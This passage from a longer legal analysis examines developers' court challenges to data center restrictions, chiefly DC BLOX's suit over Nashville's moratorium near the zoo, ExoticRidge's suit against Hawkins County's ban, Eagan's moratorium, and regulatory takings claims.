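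O'Connell also tried to stop the project through eminent domain, the government's power to take private land for public use if it pays for it. On August 4, the council voted 27–5 to let the city negotiate for the site or condemn it. The vote did not transfer the land, and DC BLOX could still argue in court that the city had no genuine public purpose for it. O'Connell also issued an executive order restricting large data centers.

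DC BLOX bought the land knowing most of this. By July 16 the moratorium, the regulations and the eminent domain bill were all before the council, and two appeals against the site's zoning classification were pending. The company will therefore find it hard to argue that it paid $23 million in reliance on the old rules. However, it may already have been bound to buy. The seller, MarketStreet, had agreed to the sale before the public outcry and said it could not block the purchase on its own. If DC BLOX was similarly bound, its reliance began when it signed the contract.

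### What DC BLOX claimed

DC BLOX sued in federal court on August 11. According to Nashville Scene, the company alleged violations of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments and described the city's actions as part of "relentless efforts to prohibit DC BLOX's lawful and vested use of its property." It asked the judge to declare the restrictions unlawful, bar the city from enforcing them, award damages, and order the city to resume work on the company's demolition, grading and building permits.

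The company based its claim to a property interest on Tennessee's vesting law, arguing that the zoning allowed a data center when it applied, so its right to that use was already vested on July 21. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the city's zoning administrator had ruled that a data center was an acceptable use under the earlier rules, and the property had already had one. The insurance and technology company Asurion had leased the building for offices and a data center.

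The Asurion point suggests that a data center was compatible with the old zoning, but it offers DC BLOX only limited support. Asurion had since moved out, and it is unclear what kind of data it stored there. A server room inside a company headquarters also differs from a building that contains little except servers.

To show arbitrary treatment, DC BLOX relied on public statements by O'Connell and Courtney Johnston, the council member for the area, and on a June 12 phone call. The company said that Wally Dietz, then the city's legal director, told it on the call that the city would do whatever it could to prevent the project. Such a remark would be good evidence of the city's purpose, but it would not make that purpose irrational, because a government may openly oppose a noisy building next to a zoo. The remark is more useful for the company's equal protection claim, which concerns another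 data center application that the city kept processing.

Dietz's successor, Tyler Yarbro, said the city was confident it had acted lawfully. City officials also disputed that the company had any vested right.

According to Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*, DC BLOX argued that the new rules came after it "secured the necessary permits for the site." Holding those permits would have made its claim to a property interest much stronger, but its request that the city resume processing them implies that it was still waiting for them. The zoo's representative later said, in front of the company's attorney, that DC BLOX had no issued building permit.

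### Tennessee's vesting statute

Tennessee's older rule, set by its courts, resembled the common-law test in most other states. In *Howe Realty Co. v. City of Nashville* (1940), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that a building permit alone did not protect an owner from a zoning change.

The Tennessee Vested Property Rights Act of 2014 made the right vest sooner. As first enacted, the act gives a developer a vested right when the local government approves a preliminary development plan, or when it issues a building permit if the project does not need such a plan. The local standards in force at that point continue to govern the project. For a building permit, the protection lasts as long as the permit does. For a development plan, it lasts three years at first, and up to ten for a single-phase project if the developer meets the act's deadlines.

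The original act requires an approval before rights vest, and DC BLOX had only applied for one. The company had a better argument under a recent amendment. WPLN News reported in July that a developer could now argue that its rights vested if it had filed for a permit before the local rules changed, so the new regulations might not apply to the zoo site, and that the question could end up in court.

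The Tennessee Court of Appeals has already rejected one broad reading of the act. In *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al*, neighbors challenged two unusually tall developments, and the trial judge found that the developers gained vested rights when the city passed zoning ordinances in their favor. Usman's opinion for the Court of Appeals held that this was a mistake, but upheld the dismissal of the neighbors' suit for other reasons. Because favorable zoning alone does not create vested rights, DC BLOX needed to show that its own applications had secured the old rules that allowed its building.

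### The October ruling

The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice and ruled in part that DC BLOX was inconsistent about the type of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Byrom's *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (2026) similarly reported that the company had been too unclear about which rights the city had taken.

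The wording of the complaint suggests how this could have happened. In one passage DC BLOX referred to a vested "use" of the property, and in another to its vested "project." It also asked the court to restart the processing of its permits. These are different interests:

- A vested use would let the owner put a data center on the site, but the owner would still need permits for a particular building.
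- A vested project normally depends on an approved plan or an issued permit, and DC BLOX had neither.
- A right to have the city process an application is a right to a procedure. Federal courts generally do not treat a procedure as property, because its purpose is to protect some other entitlement.

A judge cannot decide whether the city gave DC BLOX enough process, or what harm it did, without knowing which property the company had lost. If DC BLOX claimed a vested use, it had to explain how an application could create one under the 2014 act. If it claimed a vested project, it had to identify the approval. If the property was the land itself, the company still owned it, so its claim was about lost value and belonged under the rules on compensation.

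The same problem explains why the court refused a preliminary injunction. DC BLOX could hardly show that it was likely to win on a claim it had not yet stated clearly. An injunction against the moratorium alone would also have achieved little in October, because the moratorium had less than eight weeks left and the permanent regulations were already in force. To start building, the company also needed relief from the regulations, and to get it, the company had to prove its vested right.

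Press accounts disagree about how much of the suit survived. Byrom wrote that the judge dismissed three of nine claims and gave the company 21 days to refile them, which, taken literally, leaves six claims pending. But Byrom also reported that the judge had dismissed the lawsuit, and Akers described it as "largely dismissed." Neither description fits a case with six of its nine claims intact. Most likely, the judge dismissed most or all of the nine claims and let DC BLOX refile three. The due process claims were probably among the three, because a clearer complaint could fix an inconsistent description of the property. It is less certain what happened to the equal protection claim, which does not require a property interest, or to any separate claims under state law.

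The reports also differ in tone. Akers, in the Nashville Post, called the opinion "scathing" and said the judge had found no legal backing for the company's claims. A finding that DC BLOX had no property interest would hurt its case far more than a finding that it had described one badly. The chance to refile suggests that the judge had not ruled out a property interest.

### The hearing on December 1

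The 21 days ended in late October. DC BLOX does not appear to have announced an amended complaint, but the case evidently continued. Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) reported that a federal judge would hear arguments on December 1 in the company's "appeal of a dismissed lawsuit."

The word "appeal" is probably a mistake. An appeal from the federal trial court in Nashville goes to the Sixth Circuit, where three judges hear it, usually many months after the ruling. A single federal judge hearing arguments eight weeks after the dismissal was more likely considering a revised complaint, a motion to reconsider, or a new request for an injunction. No decision from the hearing appears to have been public by early December.

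The moratorium expired on the same day. Focal News called it a six-month pause, although it ran for a little over four months from the July vote. Nashville began processing data center applications again under the new regulations. DC BLOX could now apply, but those regulations do not allow a data center on its land.

### The zoning administrator's letter

The city's zoning administrator, Joey Hargis, agreed with DC BLOX about which rules applied. He wrote to the Board of Zoning Appeals on November 10 that the city could not review the company's application under the new regulations, because Tennessee law required it to apply the rules in effect on the date of filing.

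Those rules did not mention data centers, so Hargis had to fit the project into an existing category. After discussions with the company in March, Hargis classified it as an office. When the construction floor plans arrived on July 17, Hargis reclassified it as a warehouse, describing the building as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers" with a few small offices. The zoning district allowed both uses. Hargis added that the same building would have counted as a data center under the new regulations.

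The warehouse classification is open to challenge, because a warehouse stores goods, while a data center runs machines and noisy cooling equipment day and night. But DeKalb County's planners made a similar choice with their communications category. The company's case also depended on the classification, since the company would gain nothing from having the old rules apply if they did not allow a data center either.

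According to Hargis, the city received the floor plans four days before the council voted. Johnston objected that the reasoning would let a developer gain vested rights from an incomplete application, and said that a company could "draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and call it a site plan. That is a fair objection to a rule that protects any filing at all, but it is weaker here if the July plans were detailed enough for Hargis to classify the building.

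### The zoning board's decision

Johnston and the zoo both challenged the determination before the board (Elliott, 2026, *Zoo-Area Data Center Faces Setback*). On December 3 the board ruled for them. According to *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* (Montesinos, 2026), the ruling means DC BLOX cannot go ahead under the old zoning rules.

Bill Herbert, a former zoning administrator who represented the zoo, argued that a right vests only when the city issues a building permit. He also said the city had rejected a site plan in June and that the rejection still stood when the new regulations took effect. He alleged that DC BLOX had filed its first application without the required permission from the owner at the time. That allegation cannot defeat the application the company filed in July as the owner, so the building permit argument mattered more.

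Sloan answered that DC BLOX was "vested in a use" and was not claiming a vested building permit, according to Focal News' *Nashville Zoning Board Deals Setback to DC BLOX Data Center Near Zoo* (2026). Sloan told the board that the vested use was enough to keep the old rules. Hargis defended the determination, telling the board that the city could not "change the rules midstream," but also praised the new ordinance and said, "I don't like the outcome."

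The vote was unanimous, according to Focal News' *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026). As a result of the vote, the new regulations, which prohibit large data centers within half a mile of a zoo, apply to the site. The board's chair, Ross Pepper, still had doubts, calling the state law "weirdly written" and saying it presented a "statutory conundrum." Another member, Robert Ransom, expressed some sympathy for the developer before voting for the zoo.

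Hargis and Herbert may each have been partly right. A statute can provide that a right vests when the city issues the permit, and also that officials must judge the application under the rules in force when the developer filed it. On that reading, DC BLOX had no vested right on December 3, but the city still owed it a decision under the old rules. If the plans complied, the city would have to issue the permit, and the right would then vest. Herbert's reading avoids this result, but it would let a city defeat any application by delaying the permit until the council changed the law. Sloan's reading also has a weakness, because it comes close to vesting zoning rights in an owner who has only applied to use them.

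### What the board's decision means for the federal suit

DC BLOX's due process claim requires a property interest that state law recognizes, and the local board that hears zoning appeals has now said the company has none. That weakens the claim considerably but does not end it, because the board's reading of Tennessee law is not final.

DC BLOX can ask the Davidson County Chancery Court, a state trial court, to review the decision. Tennessee normally allows 60 days to file, which would give the company until about the beginning of February 2027. A judge reviewing a zoning board's decision usually defers to the board on the facts but interprets statutes independently, so Pepper's doubts about the wording could matter in court. After the hearing, the company said it had not decided whether to appeal.

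The federal judge could interpret the vesting statute without waiting for the state court. *University of Tennessee v. Elliott* (1986) requires federal courts in Section 1983 suits to respect the factual findings of a state agency that acted like a court, to the extent that the state's own courts would. But the dispute here is mainly legal, since neither side seems to doubt that the company applied in July and had no permit. The judge may still prefer to wait, as *Railroad Commission v. Pullman Co.* (1941) allows when a state court's answer to an unsettled question of state law might make a constitutional ruling unnecessary.

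If the chancery court ruled for DC BLOX, the company would have the entitlement that it failed to identify clearly in its October complaint. The city would also have to review the project under the old rules, which is most of what the company wanted. The federal suit would then be mainly about money for the delay, and the company would still have to prove unfair procedure or arbitrary action.

The December 3 hearing makes both of those harder to prove. DC BLOX had notice, and its attorney argued the vesting question before a board that could have ruled in its favor. The company can still complain about the months before the hearing, when its permits were on hold and nobody had formally decided whether it was exempt. But it will have trouble arguing that the final decision was irrational, because the zoning administrator and the board disagreed about a badly drafted statute, and the board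 chose a reading that a reasonable lawyer had argued for.

Hargis's letter remains the company's best evidence. The official who applied Nashville's zoning rules concluded that state law protected the project, despite preferring a different outcome. A court could treat that conclusion as strong support for the company's interpretation of the law. But Tennessee law lets the board overrule the administrator, and the determination was already under appeal, so it was a weak basis for a claim of entitlement.

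The decision may help DC BLOX in one respect, by making it harder for the city to argue that the suit is premature. The Sixth Circuit had already held in August that another Nashville developer's due process claim was ripe, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

### Due process in the other suits

ECO TIP West has a better due process claim than DC BLOX, because a state judge has already exempted its project from Chatham County's moratorium. If the judge did so because the company had a vested right, the property interest is established. The company could then point to the county's unexplained refusal to exempt its project. The county could not easily defend that refusal as legislation, because it was a decision about one company based on its own permits and spending. The county would reply that ECO TIP spoke at the public hearing in February, submitted its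 documents, and had a prompt remedy in state court. A federal court might well find this process sufficient, even though the county reached the wrong answer.

RCM Hill had no approval to point to, because the county did not issue building permits. The company could argue that its contracts to buy land were property, and that the right to build whatever the law does not forbid comes with the land. But every landowner in the county would have that same right, and the usual rule is that a legislature may change what the law forbids. RCM Hill could answer that the county had no power to impose the moratorium (the ultra vires argument), but a county does not violate due process simply by exceeding its powers under state law. The company would still have needed to use the commissioners' recorded remarks to show that the vote was arbitrary in the constitutional sense.

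## Equal protection: whether a developer or an industry was singled out

DC BLOX also accused Nashville of denying it equal protection. The Fourteenth Amendment requires a government to have a sufficient reason for treating similar people differently, so a company can bring this claim even if it has no permit, vested right, or other property interest. In land-use cases, however, courts accept almost any plausible reason, and most developers who make the claim lose.

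ExoticRidge, the bitcoin company suing Hawkins County, Tennessee, argues that the county violates equal protection by treating a whole industry worse than other industries that cause as much disturbance. DC BLOX makes what lawyers call a class-of-one claim, arguing that Nashville treated it worse than another data center developer.

### What a developer has to prove

Judges apply rational basis review to business and land-use rules, a more lenient test than those for laws that classify people by race or sex. A law passes if it could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a cable television case, the Supreme Court held that the challenger must rule out every conceivable reason for the law, including reasons the legislature never considered. The government does not have to produce evidence. Under *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), it can also address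 one problem at a time, so a county may restrict data centers without also restricting noisy factories.

Tennessee's courts have been about as lenient. In *Riggs v. Burson* (1997), the state's Supreme Court upheld a ban on heliports within nine miles of a national park and wrote that "specific evidence is not necessary" to establish a rational basis. The Institute for Justice (2019), a libertarian law firm, argued in a brief that the statement meant only that the heliport owners had failed to plead a proper case.

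*City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) is the best-known zoning case that a plaintiff won under rational basis review. A Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, though not for apartment buildings or nursing homes, and then refused to issue it. The city cited the neighbors' fears, a school across the street, a flood plain and the number of residents. The Supreme Court held that the neighbors' dislike was not a legitimate reason, and that the city's other concerns applied just as much to buildings it allowed. The case appeals to developers because residents' opposition also led to many data center moratoriums. But officials may consider physical effects such as noise and power use, and Cleburne could show no comparable effects from the group home.

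In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court confirmed that a single person can bring an equal protection claim. An Illinois village had demanded a 33-foot easement across Grace Olech's land to connect her home to the water supply, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. The Court let her sue because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from similar owners with no rational basis. She also alleged that the village resented an earlier lawsuit, but the Court did not rely on this. Justice Stephen Breyer agreed with the result but thought the alleged ill will mattered, because without it any uneven zoning decision could become a constitutional case.

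Olech could point to neighbors who had wanted the same connection from the same village. A developer needs a similarly close match, because any relevant difference between two projects gives the city a reason to treat them differently. The purpose of the rule determines which differences are relevant. If a city wants to limit noise, for example, the loudness of each building and its distance from homes are relevant.

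Nashville recently lost a case on this point. In *Elijah Shaw et al. v. Metropolitan Government of Nashville and Davidson County*, a hairstylist and the owner of a home recording studio challenged a rule that let them see only six customers a day, while some other home businesses could see 12. The Tennessee Court of Appeals found no rational reason for the difference that was relevant to the law's purpose. In March 2026 a Davidson County court permanently barred the city from enforcing the limit, according to the Institute for Justice (2026). The Beacon Center, which now represents ExoticRidge, helped represent the two owners, who had sued in 2017.

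### The other data center application in Nashville

DC BLOX alleges that Nashville put the company's permits on hold but kept processing another data center's application that was pending when the moratorium began, according to Axios. If that is true, it could be strong evidence of unequal treatment, because the council had paused all data center permits and the city made an exception for one developer that it refused to DC BLOX.

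Press coverage of the lawsuit does not name the other project. The data center that Fisk University announced in May for its North Nashville campus is an obvious candidate. Nashville Banner and Techstrong.it both mention Fisk's plan in their reports on the suit, but neither says it is the other project.

Fisk would be an awkward comparison for DC BLOX to rely on. WPLN's *Nashville passes first regulations on data centers* reports that the council acted largely in response to public outcry over both projects, which would make it harder to argue that the moratorium was aimed at DC BLOX alone. The company could still argue that the city enforced the moratorium selectively.

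Whichever project it was, Nashville could defend treating it differently if its developer already had a building permit or if its site was not beside a zoo. The zoning board's December decision that DC BLOX had no right to proceed under the old rules also helps the city, because a project that had that right would not be a fair comparison.

The city's general reasons for the moratorium vary in strength. Noise is a good reason for caution at this site because of the animals next door. Power demand is a weaker reason because the planned building would need only 10 megawatts, although the council did not have to write its rule around one building. Water matters less to the selective enforcement complaint, unless the two projects would use very different amounts.

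The city also said it needed time. Council member Mike Cortese wrote in an email that the new regulations might take several months and that the moratorium would pause development until they were finished. The council passed regulations on the same night as the moratorium, which makes a pause look less necessary. But Courtney Johnston, the moratorium's sponsor, said it would give the council time to refine the policy and deal with environmental concerns. That reason is enough for rational basis review, which does not require the council to have needed the whole pause.

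Axios reported that DC BLOX had offered to divide the property so that the zoo could acquire the part the company did not need. A compromise therefore seems to have been possible, but under rational basis review a city does not have to choose the least restrictive option.

Reports of the October ruling do not explain how the judge treated the equal protection count. Law360 describes the inconsistent property interest as only part of the reasoning, and that flaw would not by itself defeat an equal protection claim. The judge may have rejected this count for another reason, such as the lack of a close comparator. The denial of a preliminary injunction does not show how the judge viewed the count, because the likelihood of winning was only one part of the test.

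### Why hostile statements rarely win

DC BLOX's complaint called the moratorium a "targeted attack" and accused the council of using "every tool" and "every avenue" to stop the project. Under rational basis review, a judge asks whether a legitimate reason could support the measure, and the officials' actual motive usually does not matter. The public comments by Johnston and Mayor O'Connell therefore do not decide the case, even if they show that both wanted to stop this particular building.

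There are practical reasons for this rule. The mayor is not a member of the Metro Council, and its 40 members may have voted for the moratorium for different reasons. If a judge struck down the moratorium because of what two politicians said, the council could pass the same measure again and say less about why. A measure prompted by one project can also serve a general purpose, as Gibraltar's may have done.

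Under *Warren v. City of Athens* (2005), class-of-one plaintiffs in the Sixth Circuit can win by showing that ill will motivated the different treatment, even if they cannot rule out every conceivable reason for it. They still need a comparator, and the court reads "ill will" narrowly. In *Loesel v. City of Frankenmuth* (2012), a Michigan city had limited the size of stores after Walmart became interested in a site, and a jury awarded the landowners $3.6 million. The Sixth Circuit threw out the award and ordered a new trial because the evidence did not show that the city had acted out of ill will toward the owners.

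DC BLOX has a similar problem. O'Connell and Johnston opposed a data center beside the zoo, but nothing suggests they disliked the company before it proposed one. Olech, by contrast, alleged a grudge unrelated to her water pipe. The officials' statements would be more useful if DC BLOX could first show that a nearly identical project went ahead, because they would then give a judge reason to doubt the city's explanation for treating the two projects differently.

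### How Hawkins County came to ban data centers

ExoticRidge has better evidence of what officials were thinking, because it obtained their emails. The company wants to run an eight-megawatt bitcoin mine beside a gas plant in the farming community of Bulls Gap, WUOT (2026) reported. Hawkins County calls itself a "Constitutional Sanctuary," has no zoning and issues no building permits. The following account comes mainly from the company's complaint, *ExoticRidge Crypto Company LLC v. Hawkins County, Tennessee* (Beacon Center of Tennessee, 2026), so it gives the company's side.

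ExoticRidge received two gas generators in May 2025 and later applied for a state air pollution permit. On September 10 a local newspaper reported its plans, and residents began to demand that the county stop the mine. Six days later, Mayor Mark DeWitte reminded the county attorney and commissioners by email that the county had already adopted the County Powers Act, a state law that lets counties without zoning regulate nuisances and some land uses. DeWitte wrote that the act was the only way he could think of to keep the mine out.

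On September 22, Commissioner Robbie Palmer sent DeWitte a draft resolution to prohibit all data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Palmer and two other commissioners visited the site that afternoon and suggested that the company's chief executive, Will Daugherty, attend the commission's meeting that evening. According to ExoticRidge, none of them mentioned a ban. Daugherty learned of the resolution by phone about 15 minutes before the meeting began.

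Palmer told the meeting that nothing about ExoticRidge worried him, but that the county did not know who else might come. The county attorney questioned whether the county could legally single out one operation before knowing its effect. The commissioners adopted the ban 10–2. In the resolution, they cited the industry's heavy electricity use, continuous noise, small workforce and burden on infrastructure.

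### Comparing a bitcoin mine with a glass factory

ExoticRidge compares its mine with a glass factory, an explosives plant and a 452-acre silica mine, all of which Hawkins County allows. These are weak comparators. They may be more dangerous or use more power, but they probably also employ more people, and the county could reasonably accept some noise in return for jobs. Under *Lee Optical*, the county could also start by regulating the industry that was trying to move in.

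The closest comparator is Holston Electric Cooperative, which is building a site in Bulls Gap for similar generators that burn the same ethane. ExoticRidge says the cooperative's generators will run continuously and make comparable noise. If generator noise were the county's only reason for the ban, the county would have difficulty explaining why it allows those generators but not ExoticRidge's. But Holston Electric supplies power to the public, while ExoticRidge would use its power to earn bitcoin, and cooling the mine's computers can add to the noise. A federal judge would probably accept either difference as a reason to treat the two projects differently.

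The county's concerns about electricity and infrastructure do not fit ExoticRidge, which would generate its own power and says it needs no new roads or water service. But they do fit many other data centers, and under rational basis review a rule can cover some businesses that do not cause the problem. Noise is the county's best reason. The site is within 1,000 feet of several homes and a church, according to Citizen Tribune's *Hawkins County sued over crypto mining ban*. ExoticRidge answers that the gas plant is already noisy and that its project would reduce the flaring there.

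DeWitte's later emails were damaging. He pointed out that no dairy cows lived near enough for the noise to affect their milk, doubted that the mine would lower property values, and in December called the resolution "totally unconstitutional." Like the remarks before the Hill County vote, these opinions do not bind a court. He also wrote that the county could not ban just one industry. That overstates federal equal protection law, because governments often prohibit a single kind of business.

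ExoticRidge has also pleaded equal protection under the Tennessee constitution, where it can cite the Nashville home-business case. But in that case the city allowed some home businesses twice as many customer visits as others. ExoticRidge is comparing a bitcoin mine with factories and a power supplier, so the county can point to more differences in its defense.

### The Tennessee-law claims against the ban

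The company's claims under state law look stronger. ExoticRidge argues that Tennessee courts presume that a total exclusion of a legitimate business is invalid, which shifts the burden to the county to show that the ban promotes health, safety or welfare. Palmer had admitted before the vote that he had found no literature describing bitcoin mining as a nuisance. That admission hardly matters under rational basis review, but it would hurt the county if it had to justify the ban.

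In another count, ExoticRidge argues that a ban on one use of land is zoning, and that Hawkins County had no authority to impose one without following zoning procedure. A Tennessee county that wants to zone must set up a planning commission, adopt a plan, publish notice and hold a hearing. Hawkins County did none of this and relied instead on the County Powers Act. ExoticRidge cites *Tinsley Properties v. Grundy County* (2026), in which the Tennessee Supreme Court warned local governments against "labeling a zoning act a mere exercise of police power."

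The answer may depend on whether the court treats the ban as a regulation of harmful businesses or as zoning. The County Powers Act gives counties some of the powers that cities have over businesses harmful to health, safety or welfare. A resolution setting a maximum noise level at the property line would fit that description fairly well, but a countywide ban on data centers regardless of how much noise they make looks more like zoning.

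ExoticRidge also points out that in 2023 the commissioners resolved never to adopt the County Powers Act, apparently unaware that the county had already adopted it in 2012. But a resolution not to adopt the act does not clearly repeal the earlier adoption, and one commission usually cannot prevent a later one from changing policy.

The open-meetings count is about the September 22 agenda, which did not mention data centers or cryptocurrency. Tennessee requires local governments to publish an agenda at least 48 hours before a regular meeting and forbids them from withholding items to avoid public disclosure. The county could answer that Palmer did not send the draft until the afternoon of September 22. But DeWitte had proposed using the County Powers Act six days earlier, and on the morning of the meeting he wrote that he had kept it in his "back pocket" to avoid creating a stir. A judge could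 read this as an admission that he wanted to keep the plan quiet. Even if ExoticRidge wins this count, the commissioners could vote again with proper notice.

The company also claims a vested right based on its generators, fuel contracts and permit application. It had no county approval to rely on because the county did not issue any. The state granted the air permit in January 2026, more than three months after the ban. Tennessee's protection for existing businesses also fits the case poorly, because the mine was not yet operating. The permit's date also affects damages. ExoticRidge says the ban has cost it about $120,000 a month in profits since September 2025, but it could hardly have earned them before the state let it build.

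### The county's defense and the state of the case

Before suing, ExoticRidge negotiated an agreement with DeWitte and the county attorney that would have let the mine operate, mainly in exchange for enforceable noise limits. On February 23, 2026, no commissioner would second the motion to approve it, so the commission did not vote. Residents at the meeting applauded, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Hawkins County may be headed for litigation from ExoticRidge crypto company*. The company sued five weeks later.

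The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that litigates environmental cases, offered to defend the county for free (SuperTalk 92.9's *Southern Environmental Law Center offers pro bono work on data center lawsuit*) and is now helping it fight the suit. The county's attorneys say the county has the power to regulate harmful land uses. They also advised the commissioners to clarify what the county had done and why, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Hawkins County leaders address ongoing data mining center lawsuit*.

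That is sensible advice, although it suggests that the lawyers saw weaknesses in the original resolution. A clearer explanation would help the county present the ban as a nuisance rule, but it would help less against the claim that the county needed to follow zoning procedure. The federal court does not appear to have ruled on the ban by early December 2026.

### How the ban differs from a pause

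The Hawkins County measure covers all data centers, although headlines often describe it as a ban on crypto mining. Because the ban is permanent, the county cannot say that it needs time to study the industry and write rules. It has already decided that no data center is acceptable anywhere in the county, even one that is quiet and generates its own power.

Other governments in northeast Tennessee with similar worries adopted narrower measures. *Tennessee Moratoria* (2026), a state-by-state page from Bommarito's dataset, lists a four-month pause in Sullivan County that exempted ordinary businesses processing their own data. Washington County paused data centers until June 30, 2027, and asked its planners to recommend zoning changes. Johnson City stopped new industrial applications in one zoning district for a year, but exempted those already on file. At the same meeting, it adopted standards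 for data centers, including a 200-foot separation from homes.

These measures are easier to defend against a claim of unequal treatment because each government can connect its restriction to a planning process or a physical effect. They also show that Hawkins County had alternatives, which matters little under federal rational basis review but could matter a lot if a judge applies Tennessee's presumption against total exclusions.

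### Eagan's 20-megawatt limit

Until February 17, 2027, Eagan, Minnesota, a suburb of St. Paul, bars new data centers only if they would use more than 20 megawatts or stand within 500 feet of homes, according to the City of Eagan's *Eagan establishes data center moratorium*. MPR News (2026) describes the moratorium as applying to projects that meet both conditions, but under the city's wording either one is enough. The moratorium also applies to cryptocurrency mining (FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*).

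Eagan Capital, a data center owner, sued the city of Eagan on June 15, 2026. According to CNHI, the company argues that the city lacks authority because only the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission may regulate electricity demand. The city could reply that it is regulating where large buildings go and using electricity to measure their size. MPR News reported that the company wants $50,000 in damages. It may be seeking more, because Minnesota's court rules tell plaintiffs with larger claims to state only that they seek more than $50,000.

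Press accounts do not mention an equal protection count, but a developer could base one on the moratorium's terms. A 19-megawatt data center far from homes can go ahead while a 21-megawatt one cannot, and Eagan already has two data centers, with others in development. The argument would probably fail, because any numerical limit treats projects on either side of it differently, and courts let legislatures choose a reasonable number. The Star Tribune reported that a 10-megawatt data center once counted as large, but newer ones can need hundreds of megawatts. A 20-megawatt limit is a plausible way to separate the two.

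The existing data centers are not good comparators either. In *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), the Supreme Court let the city ban pushcart vendors from the French Quarter while exempting those who had worked there for at least eight years. A city can similarly let existing data centers keep operating while it studies the effects of adding more.

Eagan's other reasons fit its rule fairly well. The 500-foot buffer addresses noise, and the 20-megawatt limit addresses power demand. The limit fits the concern about water less well, because data centers with the same power demand can use very different amounts of water, depending on how they cool their computers. Mayor Mike Maguire said the council wanted to understand the effects of the new generation of data centers, and city staff are studying them during the pause. Eagan can therefore argue that it needs time to study those effects, an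 argument Hawkins County lacks.

Minnesota developers can also object to being singled out under state law. In *Medical Services v. City of Savage* (1992), the state's Court of Appeals held that a city could not use a moratorium just to delay or prevent a single project. But in *Pawn America Minnesota v. City of St. Louis Park* (2010), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a moratorium prompted by a single pawnshop's application, because the city had authorized a genuine study and the rule applied to other pawnshops too. Eagan's case looks closer to *Pawn America*. City officials began discussing data centers as residents asked about projects around the region, and there is no public sign that they were targeting Eagan Capital. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

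## Compensation claims, and what remains when a moratorium ends

Eagan may well persuade a court that its moratorium is lawful, which would defeat most of the claims a developer can bring. That ruling would not necessarily defeat a claim for a regulatory taking, which arises when a regulation is so burdensome that the government must pay the owner as if it had taken the property. A developer can seek this payment without disputing the government's power to restrict the land.

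A compensation claim can also bring a developer money for the months its project lost. A ruling on ultra vires or vested rights usually does not provide that money, so Shadowbox Studios may need a compensation claim in DeKalb County.

K&L Gates suggests that takings claims may attract the most attention nationally, as a way to make local governments pay for blanket bans on data centers. Developers can invoke the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of "just compensation" in every state, whereas the argument that a county has no power to impose a moratorium works only in some. Even a weak claim can pressure a small county. Rivas Valenzuela reports that Hill County's leaders said they repealed their moratorium to protect taxpayers from liability in RCM Hill's suit.

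### When a restriction becomes a taking

The strictest rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. A trial court found that the ban made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a regulation removing all economically beneficial use of land is a per se, or automatic, taking, whatever public purpose it serves. The government can avoid paying only if existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

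Few owners lose all of their land's value. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the owner of a coastal wetland claimed $3.15 million because the state would not let him fill it for a subdivision. He could still build a house on the dry part, which gave the land a development value of $200,000. The Supreme Court held that *Lucas* did not apply, although the owner had lost about 94% of the value he claimed.

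An owner with a partial loss has to rely on *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court considered three factors:

- the economic impact of the regulation on the owner;
- how far it interfered with the owner's "distinct investment-backed expectations";
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a rule that spreads benefits and burdens across a community.

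The owner lost, partly because it could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. The factors have no fixed weights, so outcomes are hard to predict, but governments usually win.

A moratorium complicates the analysis because it can stop all building on a site, but only temporarily. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the agency had halted nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The owners argued that *Lucas* required payment because they had lost all use of their land for that period.

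The Supreme Court disagreed, 6 to 3, holding that judges must look at the owner's whole interest in the land, including the years after the moratorium, when the land can recover its value. A 32-month moratorium was therefore not automatically a taking, and the owners would have had to win under *Penn Central*, which they had not pursued on appeal. Justice John Paul Stevens also worried that if governments had to pay for every pause, officials would rush their planning or skip it.

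The decision does not rule out claims against long moratoriums. Stevens wrote that courts might view one lasting more than a year with "special skepticism," but declined to set a limit. Most data center moratoriums are planned to last a year or less, although repeated extensions could make one last longer.

### The value of the Hill County land

RCM Hill had contracts to buy "more than 800 acres" at an average of roughly $100,000 an acre. County records appraised most of the land at $7,100 an acre. The company argued that the moratorium reduced the land to something close to that farm value. For exactly 800 acres, the figures are:

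| | Per acre | 800 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Contract price, assuming a data center | $100,000 | $80 million |
| Appraised value as farmland | $7,100 | $5.68 million |
| Difference | $92,900 | $74.32 million |

The land would lose about 93% of its value. The company did not give the exact acreage. The site would need to cover about 1,076 acres for the loss to reach $100 million, but it was probably much closer to 800, given the reported total price of just over $80 million.

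Land values alone therefore do not explain the claim for more than $100 million. RCM Hill gave that figure as the county's potential liability, and elsewhere predicted losses in the "hundreds of millions" if it missed ERCOT's one-time study. It did not itemize either amount, and in its formal request for relief it left the amount to be decided at trial.

Most of the $74 million would also have gone to the four landowners, not RCM Hill. They stood to receive about $80 million for farmland worth less than $6 million. RCM Hill would have paid that price and made its profit by reselling the site, with power and permissions attached, for more than $80 million. It did not estimate the resale price. It had spent nearly $1 million.

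RCM Hill argued that its contracts were now worth "less than zero" because it would be paying $100,000 an acre for land worth $7,100. That would be fair if it had to complete the purchases. If it could let the contracts expire, it would lose only its deposits, the other money it had spent and the chance of a profit.

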